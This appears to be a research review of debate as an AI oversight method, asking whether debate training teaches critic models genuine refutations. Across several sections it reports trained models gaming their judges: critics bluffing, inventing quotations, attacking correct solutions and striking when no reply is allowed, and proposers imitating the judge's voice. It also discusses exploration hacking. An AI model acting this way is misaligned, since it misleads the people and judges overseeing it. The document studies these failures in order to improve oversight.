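The algebraic refutation of Euler's polynomial, n² + n + 41, needs only two skills from school: choosing a suitable value of n and taking out a common factor. A critic could practise and be rewarded for each skill in a separate debate. It has to choose a suitable value, such as n = 7, to refute "n² + 7 is never a multiple of 7", and take out the common factor of 5 to refute "5n + 5m is prime for some positive whole numbers n and m". A critic that improves at both skills could become much more likely to combine them on Euler's polynomial, as models did with string functions.

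Debate may be especially suited to this kind of learning, because many false claims fail for related reasons. For example, dividing by a quantity that might be zero invalidates arguments in algebra, calculus and statistics. A critic that has learned to check whether a denominator can be zero can do the same for a claim it has never seen.

A debater that lacked one of the skills couldn't combine them, and the judge's verdict gives little information about which skill is missing. A debater that chooses n = 41 and then makes an algebra mistake may lose by the same vote as one that chooses n = 3.

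*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a related limit in debates on programming and logic puzzles. A critic helped the judge only if the critic was already better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, adding a critic improved the judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The study did not train the debaters, so it leaves open whether training could give a critic the ability it needs.

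### An opponent that makes harder claims

A changing proposer could supply the easier claims that a critic needs for practice. For example, it could start with simpler versions of Euler's polynomial, n² + n + 41. The claim that n² + n + 5 is prime for every whole number n first fails at n = 4, where the value is 25. With 11 as the constant term, the first failure is at n = 10, and with 17 it is at n = 16. A critic that tries values in order will refute the first claim almost immediately, but will take longer each time if the proposer moves on to 11, 17 and finally 41. Setting n equal to the constant term refutes all of these claims, so the critic would have a growing incentive to use that method and could learn it from its earlier successes.

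The proposer's reward does not ensure that claims arrive in this order. Suppose that the judge sides with the critic whenever it gives a valid refutation and with the proposer otherwise, and that the critic starts with these success rates:

| False claim: always prime | Chance that a critique refutes it | Proposer's expected reward | Groups of eight with both refutations and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
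| n² + n + 5 | 90% | 0.10 | 57% |
| n² + n + 11 | 30% | 0.70 | 94% |
| n² + n + 41 | 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.08% |

The critic would learn most from the claim with 11, but the proposer gets the most reward from the claim with 41. If the proposer changes gradually and spends a while on the claim with 11, the critic may catch up in time. If it moves straight to the one with 41, the critic will almost never earn a reward for a refutation. A true claim would earn the proposer about as much, so the reward doesn't force it to lie or discourage this particular lie.

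In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer answered problems from a fixed set, so the critic could practice only on the mistakes the proposer made on those problems. A developer could widen the range of errors by adding false claims of graded difficulty and assigning the proposer to defend them. That would give the critic useful practice, but it would conflict with the principle that debaters should be free to argue for the truth.

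There is little direct evidence on whether a learning opponent helps. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, so they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Instead of training, Arcadia Alignment selected the best of several samples, which takes less compute, and got a different result. On 28 questions, selecting the best critiques as well as the best solutions gave no measurable gain over using an ordinary critic. Both comparisons measured the proposer's accuracy, so neither shows whether harder claims taught a critic new refutations.

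### Learning what the judge will accept

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that do not know in advance which arguments will convince the judge. Each round begins with a question that has two possible answers. The proposer picks one, the two sides exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know the set of possible judges, but nobody tells them which judge they face or whether the proposer's answer was correct. The aim is to give few wrong answers over many rounds. This is an online learning problem, meaning that the learner has to act while it is still learning.

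In one of the paper's examples, a proposer answers the same question every round, using one of two arguments. One is conclusive, so the judge reaches the correct verdict whatever the critic replies. The other is weak, and the critic's reply decides the verdict. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only after losing. If the critic always agrees, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, as happens a quarter of the time, wins every round and never corrects its answer. If the critic objects whenever an objection could succeed, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

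One common measure of a critic is its number of losses in the worst case. Even a critic that always agrees is optimal by this measure, because any critic would lose every round to a proposer that always had a conclusive argument. Lechner and colleagues therefore recommend judging the critic by its regret, the number of rounds it lost minus the number it could not have won. The win rate of a language-model critic has the same weakness. A critic that wins 20% of its debates may have refuted every false claim or missed most of them, depending on how many claims were false.

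Low regret in the worst case does not guarantee learning either. In another example, almost every question has a hidden bit (0 or 1), and the proposer's answer is safe from refutation only if its argument matches the bit. The correct answer to all these questions is 0, but a proposer that always faces new questions will guess the bit wrong half the time and lose those rounds. One special question has an unknown answer, which the judge's verdict reveals regardless of the arguments. Debaters that cooperate remember this verdict and make at most one mistake in total. An opposed proposer might instead guess at random whenever the special question returns. If that question comes up every round, the proposer will be wrong about half the time, yet its worst-case regret will be no higher than the hidden bits already made unavoidable.

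Lechner and colleagues' theorem shows that a pair of opposed debaters can have the best possible worst-case regret and still fail to learn. This is a narrower result than their introduction of the example suggests, which presents it as a case in which opposed debaters cannot learn. A proposer that remembered the verdict would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake, even if the critic opposed it in every round. The example is therefore a better reason to be careful about what "optimal play" means than to replace opposition with cooperation.

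They also find that debaters are very sensitive to wrong verdicts. If cooperating debaters can limit themselves to d mistakes when the judge is reliable, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d when the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k errors, it grows roughly like k plus smaller terms.

Training a neural network differs from this theoretical model in several ways. The debaters in the theorems choose from a finite list of arguments and can try any of them, so no refutation is too rare to be sampled. They do not know the judge, but they know the set of possible judges and can work out the consequences of every verdict. A language model instead adjusts its weights after each batch and may generalise from one question to another in ways the theorems do not cover. The theoretical model also uses one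 yes-or-no verdict per round, while Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes. Finally, a developer could not easily reward two language models for cooperating to avoid mistakes, because the judge cannot tell when they have made one.

### What an exploration guarantee would have to show

Regret would be a natural way to measure missing refutations, but calculating it requires knowing which debates the critic could have won. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues depends on this kind of knowledge, because its exploration guarantee is evidence that the debaters are not missing substantial reward by failing to try good strategies.

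Buhl and colleagues are mainly concerned with exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. Training also fails to reinforce a refutation that a critic has never sampled, even if the critic is not avoiding it deliberately. Buhl and colleagues list this possibility separately, as training that stops at a local optimum (a point where no small change brings more reward), and say they have no good evidence against it. They would use diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs to show that training has converged, but both can also appear when training has not yet strengthened a rare refutation.

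They do not yet know how to obtain a guarantee, and they suggest six possible sources of evidence. Two involve analysing the inside of the model, and they expect that new methods of this kind will be necessary. Another is to study models that researchers have deliberately trained to avoid exploring. The remaining three are easier to apply to a critic whose missing refutation nobody knows:

- **Sampling a trusted model many times.** If one of 10,000 critiques contains a refutation that the trained critic never uses, the critic is clearly forgoing reward. If none does, a refutation may still exist, and further training might still lead the critic to it.
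- **Training the critic further against a fixed proposer.** If the proposer's reward falls, the critic had something left to learn. If it stays the same, the proposer's claims may be true, or the extra training may have missed the refutation as well.
- **Training a second model to predict the gains from more exploration.** Its predictions would need testing on claims whose refutations researchers know but have kept out of training. They would carry over to unknown refutations only if those resembled the known ones.

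All three can reveal a missing refutation more easily than they can rule one out. A guarantee that none is missing would need an argument that covers strategies nobody has seen, which is presumably why Buhl and colleagues hope to get one by looking inside the model.

Even a sound guarantee might permit some missing refutations, because it limits only the average reward the debaters forgo. Suppose the critic misses a refutation on 2% of the proposer's claims, and each refutation would have raised the critic's reward from 0.1 to 1. The average loss is only 0.018, which may not count as substantial. If the proposer then learns to make such claims half the time, the loss rises to 0.45. The guarantee therefore has to cover the claims the proposer would make after learning what the critic misses. The safety case does allow for a small error rate, since it applies only where a few mistakes can do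 little damage and training continues during use.

The guarantee also depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues note that it is much more useful when developers are confident in the reward, because with a bad reward, more exploration does not necessarily improve behaviour. In the table of eight critiques, a critic that found everything the judge rewards would have found the most convincing false factorisation. Evidence that a critic has found everything the judge rewards is therefore evidence about refutations only if the judge reliably prefers refutations to bluffs.

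A critic commenting on the version published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argued that ordinary exploration problems might be fatal even without exploration hacking, because the number of possible debates grows exponentially with their length and training can sample only a tiny fraction of them. The critic also expected further reinforcement learning to keep improving the debaters, so developers would need some other way to decide when they were good enough.

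To get a partial estimate of how often a critic misses refutations, researchers could keep 100 claims with known refutations out of training and see how many it refutes. If it refuted all 100, its failure rate on similar claims would be below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But researchers can include only refutations that somebody has already found, and the ones a critic misses are likely to be harder.

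## What critics trained in debate have learned

Debate training has changed how critics argue, but the main published experiments do not show that it taught them refutations their base models never sampled. The researchers measured how often each side won, how accurate the judge was and how often the proposer was right. They also published some of the critics' arguments, which range from a sound mathematical refutation to unsupported complaints.

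### More quotation but little refutation

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. Two copies of the model defended assigned answers, one right and one wrong. Both could read the story, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. The training used a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that samples two versions of a speech and raises the probability of the one that wins more of the judge's confidence. As in reinforcement learning, the model learns only from speeches it has sampled.

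The trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before this training, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Better refutation seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates, compared with 75% when it read speeches for both answers by models that never saw each other's arguments. Debates with a single round of speeches, and so no chance to reply, worked as well as debates with two.

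The clearest change was that the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. In one debate that Arnesen and colleagues print, each side replies that the other has misinterpreted a character's words. Either side can say this about any quotation, so it does not help the judge tell which side is right.

### Debate training with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues used a stronger model and harder problems. A single Gemini model played both proposer and critic before a weaker judge, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the proposer. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems alone. The debating model began slightly below that and soon passed it.

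The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and subtracted a penalty from the critic's reward if it wrote more. They compared debate with two kinds of training that had no critic:

| Source of the proposer's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict without a critique | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
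| Comparison with the known answer | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on known answers. The gain was only 2.1 percentage points, and the published analysis somewhat overstates its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Debate also kept accuracy near its peak for longer. Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an approving critic. It did this in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training, and its accuracy fell. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

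All these accuracy figures measure the proposer, which can improve even if the critic learns no new refutations. Objections the critic could already make may be enough to discourage careless solutions. A critique may also help by prompting the judge to recheck the solution, even if the objection is invalid.

One variant shows that the proposer's accuracy reveals little about the critic's behavior. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and told both debaters to mislead it. The proposer soon ignored this instruction and learned to solve the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as in debates with ordinary prompts. But the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge often believed it.

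### Valid objections, nitpicks and bluffs

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By late in training it rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. It had learned to object in two main ways. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. It also objected to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. These objections sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

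Pointing out a skipped step is a fair criticism, but it does not show that the answer is wrong. Some of the objections Kenton and colleagues call valid may therefore not be refutations in the sense this test requires.

The decline in concessions would also complicate any comparison with the base model. Suppose the untrained critic concedes on half of the wrong solutions and refutes 40% of the rest, or 20% of the total. If training only stops it from conceding, it could refute 40% of all wrong solutions without having learned any new arguments. A fair comparison would give the base model a prompt that forbids concessions. Kenton and colleagues already have such a prompt, which tells the critic never to suggest that a solution is correct.

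One of the published critiques, from 65% of the way through a run, is a real refutation. The problem gives positive numbers x, y and z that satisfy

(x/y + y/z + z/x) + (y/x + z/y + x/z) = 8

and asks for the smallest possible product of the two brackets. If E is the value of the first bracket, the product is E(8 − E). The proposer showed that E must be at least (√105 − 3)/2, or about 3.62, and assumed that it could equal this bound. This gave a minimum of about 15.86. The critic replied that E cannot equal the bound, because the cubic equation whose roots should be x/y, y/z and z/x would then have only one real root.

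A judge can confirm this. At the bound, the graph of the cubic has no peak or trough, so it could have three real roots only if they were all equal. The product of the roots is 1, so each would be 1 and E would be 3 instead of 3.62. The critique has a small gap because it doesn't rule out E = 8 − 3.62, which would give the same product, but swapping the two brackets rules that out too. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97.

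This is the kind of argument that debate is supposed to produce, but a single example cannot show whether the critic learned it from debate training. Checking whether a bound can be reached is a standard step in such problems, so the critic may have been able to write the same objection before that training. Researchers could check by sampling 1,024 critiques of this solution from the earlier model.

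Another critique, from 60% of the way through a run, is a bluff. The problem was to find when log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, and the proposer correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic said the proposer had been wrong to reject x = 1, but that value gives the terms 0, 1 and 2/3, which cannot be geometric because 0 times any ratio is 0, not 1. The judge worked through the solution again and rejected the objection.

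Both the refutation and the bluff contain the phrase "single, outcome-changing error", which comes from the critic's prompt. Late in training, the critic was therefore presenting good and bad objections in almost the same words, so a grader has to check the mathematics to tell them apart.

A third example comes from a run with a weakened judge. The critic asked the judge to look closely at the proposer's calculus without naming a mistake, and the calculus contained none. One of the critic's prompts includes an instruction to do this when it can't find an error, so the objection may come more from the prompt than from training.

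### How the judge affected what the critic learned

The weakened judge could not reason privately before its verdict and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Against it, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Almost all of its valid critiques caught copying mistakes. The starting model was the same as before, so the difference in the critic's behavior probably came from what the judge accepted.

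Letting the proposer reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate, and the proposer's accuracy nearly matched that of debates with the stronger judge and no reply. But the critic still bluffed, so a reply can protect the judge from false objections without teaching the critic to find valid ones. The proposer's replies also became more aggressive, with bold type and capital letters.

Even with the stronger judge, a critic with no word limit quickly learned to write at length and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Their word limits prevented the long arguments but also make some refutations hard to express. The critic in the inequality problem stated that the cubic had only one real root and left the judge to prove it. A refutation that needs several such steps might not fit into 150 words.

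Another of their experiments suggests why persuasion may be easier to learn than refutation. They trained proposers, without a critic, on only 20% of the problems. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones became much wider when the reward was based on known answers, but only slightly wider when it was based on the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If the same is true of critics, a bluff that works on one solution will earn rewards on many others, while a refutation of a particular error may earn them only occasionally.

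### Why the critic's early plateau is hard to interpret

The critic's average reward stopped rising fairly early in training. This does not necessarily mean it had stopped learning, because its opponent, the proposer, was improving too. If the judge were always right, the critic's average reward would equal the share of wrong solutions. That share fell from about 35% at the start to about 25% when the proposer was at its best, so even a critic that refuted every error would have earned less as training went on.

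To get around this problem, Kenton and colleagues had copies of the debaters from different points in the run with the 100-word limit play each other. Each copy played opponents from up to 5% of the run earlier or later. During roughly the first quarter of training, later critics beat the same proposer more often than earlier ones did, but after that the critics showed no consistent improvement. The proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through.

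The critic therefore seems to have made most of its measurable progress early, but small gains could easily go undetected in this comparison. If a critic learned to refute an unusual error that appears in 1% of solutions, its win rate would rise by at most one percentage point. It could also replace some of its bluffs with refutations and win as often as before. As the calculations for a single rare refutation showed, a long flat period can also come before a rapid rise.

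### Knowing that a solution is wrong

Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether the critic could have done better. They fixed the proposer, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic, this time with access to the correct answers when calculating rewards. They tried two versions:

- **Classifying solutions:** the critic said whether a solution was right or wrong and earned a reward if its assessment was correct.
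- **Convincing the judge:** the critic earned a reward if the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its argument. It therefore had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including new ones, but it improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth.

The results differ partly because a critic can know that a solution is wrong without knowing where the error is. It can solve the problem privately and compare answers. In the inequality problem, a critic that worked out the true minimum of 15.97 would know that the proposer's 15.86 was wrong. But it could not refute the answer by finding values of x, y and z with a smaller product, because 15.86 is below the minimum. It would have to show that the product cannot be as low as 15.86 or persuade the judge to trust its own solution.

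Outside debate, *Critique-RL* (2025) similarly distinguishes judging whether an answer is correct from writing feedback that helps another model improve it. The researchers first rewarded the critic according to whether the other model's attempts were correct, but this indirect reward did not produce good critics.

Convincing a judge is also hard if the judge rarely changes its verdict. Suppose the judge would reach the right verdict on 80 of 100 solutions whatever the critic wrote. The critic can then learn only from the other 20. If the critic persuades the judge on five of them, the judge will be right 85% of the time, even if the critic itself classifies 95% of the solutions correctly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy, for the critic to learn quickly.

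A third possibility is that the critic rarely wrote a valid refutation. The experiment can't distinguish this from a judge that rarely changed its verdict, because it measured only the critic's average reward during training. A critic that refuted errors in 5% of its attempts and one that never refuted any could both make slow progress.

Faster progress would not have proved that the critic was learning refutations either. A critic that classified solutions well could learn one persuasive bluff, use it only on solutions it classified as wrong, and earn as much reward as a critic that explained each error correctly. Kenton and colleagues did not analyse the arguments from these runs in detail, so nobody knows whether bluffs or correct explanations became more common.

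The researchers describe the classification result as confirming that the model had a latent ability to recognise wrong solutions. But the critic reached this level only after training on labelled solutions, so some of the ability could have been new. Either way, the result concerns the critic's verdicts rather than its refutations.

A follow-up experiment could show what was holding the critic back. Researchers could collect wrong solutions, sample many critiques of each from the untrained critic, and have a reliable grader look for valid refutations, regardless of the judge's votes. If the grader found many valid refutations that the judge had rejected, a better judge would probably help. If there were almost no valid refutations, the critic would also need to learn new arguments.

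### Critics that learned to attack correct solutions

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues, whose critics became better at defeating correct solutions. In the Wells study, copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct debated fairly difficult problems from the MATH dataset. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model. Some debates ended after one critique, while in others the proposer replied and the critic had the last word.

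The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the smaller judge, debate did better than training without a critic but not as well as training on known answers. But in the longer debates, the smaller judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The same thing happened more gradually with the Qwen judge.

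The critics learned to condemn almost every solution harshly, for example by insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. In the longer debates, they also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack the solution in their final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

A proposer can keep improving in these conditions as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. For example, if the critic's attacks reduce the acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct solutions and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but the proposer still does better by being correct.

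The choice of problems may have encouraged these attacks. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training, which left the critic few errors to refute. If 90% of the 512 debates in each training step began with a correct solution, about 461 solutions would be correct and 51 wrong. The critic would then win more debates by persuading the judge to reject a fifth of the correct solutions (about 92) than by refuting every wrong one.

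The trained critic's tactic of agreeing first and attacking later may have been new. Agreeing and attacking are both ordinary moves, but the untrained critic may have had little reason to combine them across two turns. If the tactic was new, debate training can produce new combinations of familiar moves, as reinforcement learning did with string functions. But nobody counted how often the untrained critic used it, and it works by leaving the proposer no chance to reply, not by refuting anything.

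The published results come from a single random seed and one dataset. Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for training without a critic, and they did not test a critic that stayed fixed during training. They limited each turn to 768 tokens, which may have left the critic too little space to find real errors. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, stronger models and word limits on critiques, so it is unclear which of these differences explains why their critics lowered the judge's accuracy less.

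### A failed attempt at prover–estimator debate

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested the prover–estimator rules described earlier, in which the critic (the estimator) gives probabilities instead of locating a flaw. The proposer (the prover) defended an answer to a reading-comprehension question by repeatedly dividing it into smaller claims, and a stronger language model checked the last claim.

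Both players started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B. The estimator trained directly on whether its claims were true, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover trained with GRPO. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and the prover's average reward was usually negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also showed no clear progress. In a transcript from the 3B run, the smaller claims have little to do with the original one, and the estimator gives them probabilities close to 50%.

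Guan and Hou conclude that standard training methods cannot teach models the behavior the game rewards, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their evidence is weak. The prover received only one update every five iterations, or about 20 per 100, and its KL divergence from the original model hardly changed, so it had barely begun to learn any new strategy. The estimator failed to improve even when it trained on the correct labels, so the problems were not limited to the competition between the players. The 8B run took four days to complete 120 iterations, which made longer training impractical.

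The experiment would have revealed little about refutations even if it had succeeded, because an estimator never has to explain why a claim is false. Guan and Hou also had no measure of how well either player could expose hidden flaws.

### Nobody has sampled the critics enough

None of these four studies measured valid refutations at large k before and after training, so they cannot show whether debate training taught a critic refutations its base model never sampled. The most common changes they describe, such as fewer concessions, more quotations and harsher criticism, could all come from making existing behaviour more frequent.

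Studies of untrained debaters do not establish which refutations a base model never samples. Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 critiques of each solution but ranked them by their effect on the judge, not by validity. Even if all 50 were invalid, the true rate of valid critiques could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also had no debate training.

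The models trained by Kenton and colleagues would suit this measurement because their mathematics problems have known answers, the proposer still made many mistakes, and at least some of the critic's objections were real refutations. Researchers could run the before-and-after test on a fixed set of wrong solutions. The set should include some from late in training, because those contain the errors that persisted despite the critic.

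They would also need to sample critiques from the model trained only on known answers. In the debate runs, the proposer and critic shared weights, so practice at solving problems could have made the model a better critic too. Suppose the debate-trained model refutes 30 solutions that the original model never refuted. If the model trained on known answers refutes 28 of the same 30, most of the improvement probably came from learning mathematics rather than from practice at criticising solutions.
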